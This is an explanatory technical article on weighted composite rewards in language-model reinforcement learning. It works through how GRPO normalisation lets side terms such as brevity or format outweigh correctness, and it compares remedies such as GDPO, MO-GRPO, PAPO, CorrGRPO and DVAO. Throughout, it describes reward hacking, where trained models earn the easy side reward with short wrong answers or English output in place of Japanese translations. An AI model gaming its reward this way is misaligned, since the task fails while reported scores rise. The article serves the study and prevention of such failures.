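# How Side Terms in a Composite Reward Come to Dominate Training or Be Ignored

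## What is a composite reward, and why are small terms added to it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by attempting it many times and receiving a numerical score, the reward, for what it does. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and large language models that solve mathematical problems or write code. A designer usually starts with one score for the result that matters most, such as a correct answer, and adds smaller scores for brevity, tidy formatting, low energy use or safe conduct. The total is called a composite reward. The small additions often work as the designer hoped, but training can also produce a program that earns the small scores and fails at the task, or one that behaves as if the small scores were absent.

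### Learning from scored attempts

The learning program, or agent, works in steps. At each step it receives a state, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the text written so far, and selects an action, such as a motor command or, for a language model, the next word fragment, called a token. A policy, written π, gives a probability to every action available in a state. In current systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

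Rewards may arrive during an attempt or only at its end, and their sum is the return. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return. When attempts are very long or have no natural end, practitioners discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that such an agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or roughly 100 steps when γ = 0.99. Language models are usually simpler because each response receives a single score when it is complete, and that score is the return.

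A designer who works this way only needs to know how to rate attempts at the task, not how to do it. This is a large part of the method's appeal, but it also causes the method's problems. Roy points out that designers write the reward with certain situations in mind, and the agent then ends up in others, where the same formula can favour the wrong behaviour.

### The weighted sum

Most composite rewards have the form

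R = R_main + w₁·R₁ + w₂·R₂

and so on for as many terms as the designer wants. R_main is the main objective, the part that measures the task itself. R₁ and R₂ are side terms (many papers say auxiliary rewards), and w₁ and w₂ are their weights, fixed numbers that the designer picks before training. A penalty is a side term that enters with a minus sign.

Suppose a language model learning to answer mathematics problems earns 1 point for a correct final answer and another 0.2 points for any response under 200 tokens, because long answers cost money and are tedious to read. Its total reward is R = R_correct + 0.2·R_short. A short correct answer earns 1.2, a long correct one 1, a short wrong one 0.2 and a long wrong one 0, which at first seems like the right ranking.

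Published rewards follow the same logic. In *MAGE* (2026), a training method for language agents that play games and complete tasks, success earns 10 points and failure costs 10, while an invalid action costs 0.5 and an overlong response at most 1. The designers of a reward for teaching models low-resource languages, in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), gave similarity of meaning a weight of 1.5 and consistent use of the target language a weight of 1.0, to mark meaning as the primary goal. They describe the language check as a hard constraint. In a sum, however, it is a price: a response that mixes languages breaks even once its similarity score is two thirds of a point higher. (Setting an actual limit is a different design.)

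Some designers say they want the side term to matter less than the main one. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) says the length penalty is usually multiplied by a small factor for this reason, but that naively mixing length and correctness often lowers performance anyway. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) calls correctness the principal term and length a secondary one, though its length term can reach a magnitude of 1, equal to the reward for a correct answer.

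### What the side terms are for

Some side terms are hints towards the goal. In Roy's example, a navigation agent is rewarded only on arrival, so it gets no feedback until it happens to reach the destination. A small reward for getting closer can greatly shorten the search, but it can also teach the agent to run in circles, collecting the same reward repeatedly. Potential-based shaping, a restricted form of hint, prevents this. Designers can also withdraw hints in stages. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trains a planning agent on a sum of partial scores for two passes through the data, on a sparser reward for two more, and on success alone for one final pass.

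Exploration bonuses reward the agent for trying things it would otherwise rarely try. *PaceReasoner* (2026) describes a model with a long and a short mode of answering. The long mode is stronger early in training, so rewarding only good answers would give the model little practice with the short mode. The reward therefore includes a bonus for valid short responses even when they disagree with the consensus of the long ones, and that part of the bonus shrinks as training goes on.

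Penalties for effort or harm account for drawbacks that the task score leaves out. In another of Roy's examples, a grasping robot should move objects while using little energy and without damaging its surroundings. A language agent can similarly waste computation. In *Long-MDR* (2026), a research agent's reward is the score for its final answer plus a completion bonus, minus penalties for behavior such as giving up after very few searches.

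Some terms are added to encode preferences about the form of a response. An early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company added a reward for the model's successor equal to the proportion of words in the target language. The early version already had a reward for putting its reasoning between designated tags, and this reward had the same weight as the one for accuracy, so side terms are not always small.

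Length is the most common preference of this kind. While training *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's team saw responses grow rapidly. Most of the growth was in the reasoning, although the judge scored only the final answer and most of the prompts did not require much thought. The team added two terms that rewarded relative shortness within each group of responses, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, each with a weight of 0.5. They also added a bonus for the shortest response if its quality was near the top. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

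A last group of terms restrains the policy. A KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) lowers the reward as the model drifts from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. An entropy bonus raises the reward when the policy acts more randomly, so that it does not settle too early on one way of acting. Both terms are optional. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak KL penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics, and the five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) use neither term.

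These purposes overlap, and the formula alone does not show which one a designer had in mind. *PaceReasoner* uses a reward for short answers as an exploration bonus, but elsewhere the same reward is used to save computing costs or to suit the designer's taste. The purpose affects how to judge the outcome. A hint succeeds if the agent learns the task, whether or not it still affects the agent's behaviour, but when designers want brevity or safety for its own sake, the final behaviour has to show it.

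### From reward to update

A learning algorithm does not use the raw reward directly. It uses the advantage: how much better a sampled action or response scored than the average the learner expected. The policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the network's parameters θ, is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) · A(s_t, a_t) ]

Here J is the average return, E is an average over sampled attempts, and A is the advantage of taking action a_t in state s_t. ∇log π is the change in parameters that would make the action more likely. The update therefore makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage scales the step.

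The learner needs some estimate of the expected score. Older methods train a second neural network for this, often about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. The algorithm samples a group of G responses to the same prompt (64 in that work, 16 for DeepSeek-R1) and compares each reward r_i with those of its group:

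A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the group's rewards from their mean. Suppose the mathematics model produces four responses to one problem, one of each kind. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.51.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.2 | +1.18 |
| Correct and long | 1.0 | +0.78 |
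| Wrong and short | 0.2 | −0.78 |
| Wrong and long | 0.0 | −1.18 |

Both correct responses become more likely, the short one most of all, and both wrong ones become less likely, as the designer intended. However, the reward terms are added before the responses are compared, so the algorithm receives only four totals. The advantage does not distinguish points earned for correctness from points earned for brevity.

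If all the responses in a group score the same, the standard deviation is zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. More importantly, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the advantages on prompts where the rewards barely differ, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias towards questions with little variation in correctness. Several teams subtract only the mean. DeepSeek did so for DeepSeek-V3.2, and *Long-MDR* did so to avoid amplifying slight fluctuations in its judge's scores from one reading to the next.

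The KL penalty can go in the reward or in the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises. Earlier practice was to subtract it from the reward at each token. GRPO puts it directly into the loss, so it is no longer part of R and never passes through the group comparison, but it still pulls against the main objective.

### Telling takeover, neglect and trade-off apart

A side term dominates training when its score rises while performance on the main objective falls well below what training on the main objective alone achieves. Testing for this requires a reference run with the same model and data but R_main as the only reward. Comparing the trained model with its starting point is not enough, because a model can improve on its starting point and still perform far worse on the main objective than the reference run.

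*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for correctness and brevity. Brevity again means fewer than 200 tokens, but here the two rewards count equally. One problem is to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. When Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, is trained on correctness alone, it works through the arithmetic in 205 tokens and gets the right answer, 4. When it is trained on the sum of the two rewards, it replies in 8 tokens, shows no working, and gives the wrong answer, 1.

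This pattern held across their experiments. The share of responses that earned the side reward climbed towards 100%, and the total reward kept rising while correctness collapsed, so an engineer who watched only the total would have thought the run was successful. The larger Qwen3-4B scored 0.220 on pass@4, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four tries, when trained on the plain sum. It scored 0.581 when trained with a rule that withheld the brevity reward from wrong answers. The second score comes from a rival method rather than the correctness-only run, but it gives a rough idea of how much the model failed to learn from the plain sum.

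Neglect is the opposite failure, in which training with the side term leaves the behaviour it targets about where training without it would. The reference run here keeps everything except the side term. In the mathematics example, which has only two terms, the correctness-only run serves for both tests, but with three or more terms the two reference runs differ. Comparing the trained model with its starting point can mislead here too. When DeepSeek tested its language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency steadily deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. Judged only against the starting point, the reward could seem to have had no effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern for length, which held steady under the full reward and grew without bound without the length penalty.

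It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that a term had no effect. During the training of *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), responses became considerably wordier, and the team brought them under control partly by increasing the length penalties. The earlier, weaker penalties may still have slowed the growth, but checking this would require a run without them.

Some loss on the main objective is an acceptable trade-off, rather than takeover or neglect, because the designer knows about it and accepts it. DeepSeek's language reward barely changed mathematics scores and slightly lowered coding scores, and the company kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. How much loss is acceptable depends on the designer's needs. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a comparison run that always applied a length penalty cut the median response from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, and the success rate fell from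 62.3% to 59.1%. A company with a large computing bill might accept losing about three percentage points of success to shorten responses by a quarter. The researchers preferred a penalty that exempts failed attempts and rare successes on hard problems.

No agreed threshold defines "well below", so borderline cases will remain a matter of judgement. But a designer who has never trained on the main objective alone does not know how much the side terms reduce performance on it, and so cannot justify calling that reduction a trade-off.

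## Why does a term's weight not tell you how much influence it has?

A term's weight sets how many points it is worth, but training depends on how responses to the same prompt differ in score. If every response earns the brevity reward, that reward cannot make one response score better than another, whatever its weight. But brevity determines the whole update, even at a tiny weight, when it is the only term that varies.

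### The effective weight

GRPO standardises the weighted sum using the group's mean and standard deviation. To follow a single term through this step, write the reward as R = w₁·R₁ + … + w_K·R_K, counting the main objective as one of the K terms. Let σ_k be the standard deviation of R_k within the group and σ_total that of R. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the advantage of response i splits into one part per term:

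A_i = Σ_k w_k·(R_k,i − mean(R_k)) / σ_total

Multiplying and dividing each part by σ_k gives

A_i = Σ_k (w_k·σ_k / σ_total)·Z_k,i

where Z_k,i = (R_k,i − mean(R_k)) / σ_k is the response's standardised score on term k. Standardised scores all have the same spread, so the factor in front of Z_k,i measures how much term k contributes. This factor, w_k·σ_k / σ_total, is the effective weight. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the same formula for a method that adjusts its weights during training, where the shared denominator means that changing one weight also changes the effective weights of the other terms.

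In the earlier example of four mathematics responses, half were correct and half were short. Both terms had a standard deviation of 0.5, so the weights of 1 and 0.2 became effective weights of 0.98 and 0.20, as the designer wanted. Now suppose a harder problem where one of 16 responses is correct and eight are short, and brevity has a weight of 0.5. A score that is either 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses that earn it. The standard deviation is therefore 0.24 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.24 and 0.25, so brevity has slightly more influence than correctness even though it is worth half as many points.

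In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved a closely related result for unweighted sums. In a very large group, if the terms are uncorrelated, the correlation between a term and the advantage is σ_k / σ_total, so the advantage mostly follows whichever term varies most. They also trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, giving equal weight to BLEURT, a learned score for translation accuracy, and jReadability, a score that favours simple Japanese. In the published training curves, which are for a model called Sarashina, readability consistently varied more than accuracy.

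Training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate language model, used as a judge, rated the trained model's translations above the original model's only 35.6% of the time. In one example, the trained model avoided difficult Japanese words by returning a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

A term can also vary widely without carrying useful information. In a simpler experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, the learner chose among 50 actions and received three rewards. For each action, the rewards shared the same underlying value but had random noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO failed to learn the two less noisy rewards, or learned them slowly, because the noisiest one dominated the total.

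### When the weight cancels out

The extreme case is when only one term varies. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a hard problem, and the reward has a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on shortness. None is correct and two are short, so the rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and six zeros. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433. Each short answer therefore gets an advantage of (0.1 − 0.025) / 0.0433 ≈ 1.73, and each long one gets about −0.58.

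Any positive weight gives the same advantages. Halving it to 0.05, for example, halves both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantage is still 1.73. In the formula, σ_total equals w_short·σ_short, so the effective weight of brevity is 1.

If one of the long answers is correct, the rewards become 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and five zeros, with a mean of 0.1375 and a standard deviation of about 0.291. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.62, and each short wrong answer gets about −0.13. This single correct answer cuts brevity's effective weight from 1 to about 0.15 and changes the advantage of a short wrong answer from strongly positive to slightly negative.

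This is common. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time gets all eight answers wrong in 43% of its groups, and a model that solves it 90% of the time gets all eight right just as often. In both cases the brevity term alone determines the update, although in the second it at least selects among correct answers.

Capping the side term does not prevent the cancellation. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained a small model without reference answers. A response earned 1 point if its final answer matched the most common answer among the eight samples and −1 otherwise. Matching responses also received a small adjustment, based on statistics of the model's own token probabilities and limited to 0.05 points in either direction. An adjustment this small can never lift a minority answer above a majority one. But when all eight responses agree, the main reward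 is constant, and the advantage is

A_i = (b_i − mean(b)) / (std(b) + ε/λ)

where b_i is the side score, λ is its weight of 0.1, and ε is the usual small constant in the denominator, here 0.000001. The weight remains only in ε/λ, which is 0.00001 and makes practically no difference. Gwak and Ritter also show that λ does not generally cancel in groups where some responses disagree. They add that advantages are not the whole story, because the size of the parameter update also depends on the gradients, on clipping and on the KL penalty.

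The extra signal can help. One version of the side term raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points over training without it, perhaps partly because the model could learn from groups that would otherwise have provided no training signal. The extra signal is also risky, because eight responses can agree on a wrong answer.

When the differences are just noise, the same arithmetic magnifies the noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on language models that recommend items to users, considers a group of eight answers in which seven tie and one scores the smallest possible step higher. That answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, as if it were fully right and the others fully wrong. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. The population standard deviation, used in the eight-answer example, would give 2.65 and −0.38.)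 Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts avoids this, because a group with tiny differences then gets tiny advantages.

A simpler fix, known as Dr. GRPO, is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the unsolved group, each short answer then gets an advantage of 0.075, about a tenth of the 0.76 that the correct answer gets in the other group. This restores the weight's intended effect, but influence still depends on how much rewards vary within a group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for a single reward of 0 or 1, the update is proportional to the standard deviation σ if the algorithm divides by it and to σ² if it does not. With one correct answer in eight, σ² is 0.11, and with four it is 0.25. Without the division, training follows the average reward as the designer wrote it, but problems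 that the model rarely solves have less influence.

### Standardising each term separately

Another option is to standardise each term before adding them together. The best-known version is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, developed at NVIDIA and described in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). *GDPO* starts with a small example of two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, so an answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the two totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. With only two answers, standardising the totals preserves which answer is better but not by how much.

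Liu and colleagues argue that an answer that satisfies both rewards should give a stronger signal than an answer that satisfies one, when the alternative satisfies neither. GDPO achieves this in three steps:

1. Standardise each reward within the group.
2. Multiply the standardised scores by their weights and add them up.
3. Standardise these sums across the whole batch, so that advantages do not grow as the designer adds rewards.

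Before the batch step, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41. Totals of 1 and 2 also give −0.71 and 0.71, because the answers differ on only one reward.

Their other example is less convincing. Three answers each have a total of 1, two of them through one reward and the third through the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would not, but with equal weights it does too, because each reward is 1 where the other is 0 and the standardised scores cancel. With equal weights, GDPO can separate a group of answers with equal totals only if there are at least three of these 0-or-1 rewards, or if the scores can take more than two values.

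The table shows the eight-answer example under three rules. The last column leaves out GDPO's batch step, which would rescale all the entries in that column by roughly the same factor.

| Group and answer | Add, then standardise (GRPO) | Add, subtract the mean only | Standardise each term, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| None correct: short | +1.73 | +0.08 | +0.17 |
| None correct: long | −0.58 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
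| One correct: long and correct | +2.62 | +0.76 | +2.32 |
| One correct: short and wrong | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.17 |
| One correct: long and wrong | −0.47 | −0.14 | −0.40 |

When no answer is correct, standardising each reward separately cuts the short answers' advantage to a tenth of what GRPO gives them. The weight of 0.1 no longer cancels, because the algorithm applies it after dividing by the standard deviation. This seems a stronger argument for the method than the number of distinct advantages.

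Liu and colleagues compared the methods by training two small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools. One reward was 0 or 1, depending on the format of the output. The other ranged from −3 to 3, depending on whether the model called the right tools with the right parameters. Training lasted 100 steps with four responses per question, and the figures are averages over five runs on a standard tool-calling benchmark.

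| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO scored higher on both measures. On the smaller model it led by 2.6 points in accuracy and 4.3 points in format, and on the larger model by 1.7 and 0.6 points. These gains are useful but small compared with what either method added to the original models.

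Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% to unstable training. Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that dividing by σ_total magnifies small format differences in groups where correctness barely varies, even though it leaves the balance between terms within a group unchanged. Without the division, a format reward worth at most 1 point may have been too weak beside a correctness reward with a range of 6. If so, the cancellation that lets brevity drive the updates on unsolved problems also taught these models the format.

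Ichihara and colleagues proposed much the same remedy several months before GDPO. Their method, Multi-Objective GRPO (MO-GRPO), standardises each reward within the group and adds the results, with no batch step. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, however widely its raw scores vary. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the advantage either, which is convenient when the rewards come from neural networks with arbitrary scales.

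In the translation experiment with Llama, MO-GRPO left readability almost unchanged, at 0.69, and raised accuracy slightly, to 0.66. The judge preferred its translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO. With the other two starting models, MO-GRPO also had the best results of the three methods tested, at 76.8% against 66.0% for GRPO with one model and 88.8% against 53.0% with the other. In the experiment with 50 actions, MO-GRPO learned all three rewards.

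In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) at Apple applied GDPO's approach to image captions. Their rewards for correctness, coverage and language quality take continuous values, and they report that standardising each reward before adding them worked better than standardising the sum. They also prove that GRPO cannot distinguish two captions with the same total reward, even if one is accurate but incomplete and the other is complete but inaccurate.

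Whether this is a defect depends on what the weights mean. If the designer has decided that a point of coverage is worth exactly a point of accuracy, captions with equal totals are equally good and deserve equal advantages. Separate standardisation replaces that trade-off with one that depends on how much each score varies within the group. If the designer only meant that both qualities matter about equally, with no particular scale in mind, the new trade-off may well be closer to what they intended.

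### Does separate standardisation take priority away from correctness?

Critics of standardising say that correctness should count for more than the side terms. A designer who awards 10 points for success and half a point for tidiness is using the scale to give success priority. Standardising removes that difference in scale, so tidiness counts as much as success unless the designer restores the priority through explicit weights.

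Explicit weights do not determine a term's influence either, because standardising magnifies rare successes. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and long, three are wrong and long, and one is wrong and short. Correctness has a weight of 1. If the algorithm adds the weighted rewards before standardising, the short wrong answer gets a positive advantage once brevity's weight exceeds 0.57. If it standardises each reward separately first, that answer scores −1 on correctness and 2.65 on brevity, so a weight of 0.38 is enough. In this group, the remedy of separate standardisation makes it easier for the side term to reward a wrong answer.

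Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, call it advantage priority inversion when a side term reverses the sign that the advantage would have under the main objective alone. They trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 8,000 tokens. Average accuracy fell from 53.4% before training to 50.9% with GDPO and 51.0% with GRPO. GDPO also kept fewer responses within the limit, 77.6% against 81.2%. On a tool-use task, GDPO made fewer calls than GRPO but was slightly less accurate, 86.9% against 87.7%.

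The alternative that Yuan and colleagues propose, Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO), also standardises the two rewards separately but combines them unequally. Where the two advantages have the same sign, it adds them as usual. Where the signs differ, it uses

A = A_main·[1 − tanh(α·|A_side| / |A_main|)]

with α as the side term's weight (and a tiny constant in the denominator, omitted here). The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so a conflicting side term can shrink the main advantage towards zero but cannot reverse it. PAPO reached 59.9% accuracy and kept 87.6% of responses within the limit.

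However, the rule does not help with unsolved problems. If every answer is wrong, A_main is zero for all of them, and only the side term is left. PAPO then standardises the combined advantages within the group again, so the weight cancels as it does in GRPO. The two short answers in the eight-answer example would again get an advantage of 1.73.

Jiang, Song and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) report the figures most damaging to GDPO in *DVAO*. They trained two Qwen3 base models to solve math problems correctly within a length limit and measured average accuracy on five benchmarks.

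| Method | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| Correctness only | 39.9% | 52.6% |
| Plain weighted sum | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| Each term standardised, no batch step | 38.8% | 45.4% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% |

Both GDPO models ended up far less accurate than before training, while at least 97.8% of their responses kept to the length limit, which meets the definition of a takeover. But separate standardisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the version without the batch step performed almost as well as the plain sum. The batch step divides all the advantages in a batch by the same number, which changes the size of the update but not the balance between the terms. The collapse may therefore have come from updates that were too large, or from some detail of this implementation. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, by contrast, removing the batch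 step occasionally caused training to fail.

Verma (2026) gives a less formal report in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training models on one or a few graphics processors. He standardised five rewards separately for a search agent, using his own variant, which he also calls GDPO. None of his four attempts beat a single combined reward that gave credit for good behaviour only when the answer was correct. He concludes that the method diluted the correctness signal, and that separate standardisation makes correlated rewards work against each other.

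The dilution is plausible, but the point about correlation is doubtful. Standardising two rewards does not change the correlation between them, so rewards that rise together still reinforce each other. One of the four runs ran out of memory and another crashed, so the runs are weak evidence about the method.

The difference in tasks helps explain the disagreement. Standardising each reward separately helped in translation, where the designers wanted both rewarded qualities in every output and one reward happened to vary more. Results are mixed when one reward is hard to earn and the other is easy. In Li and colleagues' tests of correctness and brevity, MO-GRPO collapsed much as the plain sum did. Equalising the scales of two rewards does not make them equally easy to earn, and Liu and colleagues themselves report that models often favour the easier reward regardless of its weight.

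### Changing the denominator or the weights

Two further methods leave the weighted sum unchanged and alter only what the algorithm divides it by. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first, Correlation-Normalized GRPO. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms, so GRPO takes smaller steps when the rewards rise and fall together. Hu, Jing and colleagues consider this useful, but a reward with a large scale can swamp the adjustment. In their example with three rewards, the variance of one accounts for 91% of the total. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which does not depend on scale, and divides the centred total by the square root of the sum of these correlations.

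Within a single group, this changes every advantage by the same factor, so a large-scale reward still dominates a small-scale one in the sum. But the balance across prompts changes, because groups in which only a minor term varies have much less influence on training than under GRPO. In the eight-answer example, when no answer is correct, only brevity varies. The denominator is then 1, and a short answer gets an advantage of 0.075 instead of 1.73. In the group with one correct answer, that answer gets 0.61.

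Hu and colleagues tested the method on code generation with seven reward terms, including one for passing all tests, weighted 0.60, and one for correct format, weighted 0.05. They report the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
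| 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO came first at every model size. On the benchmark from the same dataset as the training problems, the 7B model solved 24.1% of problems with CorrGRPO and 15.8% with GRPO. However, fewer of its programs ran without errors with CorrGRPO (80.7%) than with GRPO (85.5%). This may be a drawback of reducing the influence of small terms, though the reward for error-free execution, with a weight of 0.25, was not among the smallest. In tool calling, where CorrGRPO was compared only with GRPO, it raised the average score from 58.3% to 61.0% for one model and from 59.6% to 62.2% for another.

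Jiang and colleagues' Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization (DVAO) standardises each reward separately, then gives it a weight proportional to w_k·σ_k, so that rewards with more variation count for more. Multiplying a standardised score by σ_k cancels the division by σ_k that standardised it. The result is the same centred weighted sum that GRPO uses, divided by Σ w_k·σ_k instead of σ_total.

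The new denominator is never smaller than the old one, and the gap is widest when the rewards conflict, so DVAO takes smaller steps on those prompts. It reached 42.2% accuracy on the 4B model and 47.5% on the 8B model, both slightly above the plain sum. The weight still cancels when only one term varies.

Other designers adjust the weights during training. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model at Amazon to judge other models' answers by writing out a panel discussion. They used four rewards, which scored the verdict and the discussion's quality, efficiency and format. The model learned the format after about 50 steps, while the other scores were still improving. Once every response in a group has the right format, that reward contributes nothing to the advantage, so its fixed weight has no effect.

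The AdaReward rule runs on top of GDPO. The designer sets a target for each reward, and the algorithm regularly compares the target with the current average score. It raises the weight in proportion to the gap when the average is below the target, and lowers it more slowly when the average is above. Upper and lower limits keep any one weight from growing too large or vanishing, and a moving average smooths the changes. The designer has to choose the targets, limits and speeds instead of the weights, although a target score is probably easier to choose sensibly than a weight.

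The finished judge scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, while the best other model tested, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 67.1%. Much of that lead could come from the panel discussions the judge learned from before reinforcement learning. But Qian and colleagues report that adaptive weights outperformed fixed ones in a direct comparison. GDPO's batch step already enlarges the remaining signal when one reward stops varying, so any benefit from AdaReward must come from shifting the balance among the rewards that still vary.

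## When does a side term take over?

A side term can take over when a model can score well on it without doing the task. This can happen when the side reward is easier to earn than the main one, so training settles on the behavior that earns it. It can also happen when the side terms penalize attempts at the task, so the model scores best by doing nothing.

### When the side reward is easier to earn

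Li and colleagues analysed the first version in a model small enough to solve. A policy receives one prompt and chooses among three actions. The main and side rewards are each 0 or 1.

- The null action earns nothing.
- The side-favouring action always earns the side reward, and earns the main reward as well with probability η.
- The main-favouring action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the main reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

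The number η is the compatibility of the two rewards, the chance that one response satisfies both. The success rate ρ measures how reliably an honest attempt at the task works when it does not also earn the side reward. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the averages are:

| Action | Main reward | Side reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Side-favouring | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Main-favouring | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

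The main-favouring action solves the task nine times as often but has the lower total. With an equal-weight sum, the side-favouring action's total is higher by (1 − η)(1 − ρ). This gap is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1, even if honest attempts succeed 99% of the time.

Li and colleagues prove that under GRPO the probability of the side-favouring action approaches 1 from any starting point, even one where the main-favouring action is far ahead. The theorem covers every symmetric rule for combining the two rewards, meaning a rule whose total stays the same if the rewards are swapped, provided that one success scores higher than none and two successes score at least as high as one.

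1. If the other responses in a group stay fixed, raising a response's reward never lowers its advantage.
2. With probability η, both actions earn both rewards. In the remaining cases the side-favouring action is certain to earn one reward, and the main-favouring action earns one only with probability ρ. The side-favouring action therefore has the higher average advantage.
3. Advantages within a group add up to zero. The best action must then have a positive average advantage and the null action a negative one, so the null action gradually disappears.
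4. Once only two actions remain, the better one has a positive average advantage and the other a negative one. The side-favouring action grows until it has all the probability.

The main-favouring action can still gain probability at first, because training reinforces an action in proportion to how often the policy samples it. Li and colleagues computed a case that starts with 45% of the probability on the main-favouring action and only 5% on the side-favouring one, with η and ρ as in the table. The main-favouring action's probability rose at first, but after about 10,000 updates the side-favouring action had 99%. If the designer's real goal is 90% correctness and 10% the side reward, the policy's value rises and then falls to 0.19, although the main-favouring action is worth 0.83.

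The theorem covers only a single decision with rewards of 0 or 1, whereas a language model makes thousands of decisions and shares its parameters across prompts. It describes the average update, without sampling noise. It also describes the limit of infinite training. In one computed case, with ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, the takeover took a million updates, far more than the experiments below ran. The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, where the outcome can depend on the starting point.

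The theorem can also be read more simply. With equal weights, the side-favouring action has the highest average total, so the theorem mostly shows that training finds the best policy for the reward it receives. If the designer actually values a main success at w_main and a side success at w_side, the side-favouring action is the wrong outcome only when ρ·w_main is greater than w_side.

### Brevity, negative answers and fast programs

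Li and colleagues then trained language models for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems, with responses capped at 512 tokens. Correctness was always the main objective. One side reward was for responses under 200 tokens, and the other was for a negative final answer, to imitate a flaw in a grader. Only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table shows pass@4 on held-out problems for two sizes of Qwen3.

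| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Equal sum, no division (Dr. GRPO) | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
| Each standardised, then added (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
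| Paid only if both are earned | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
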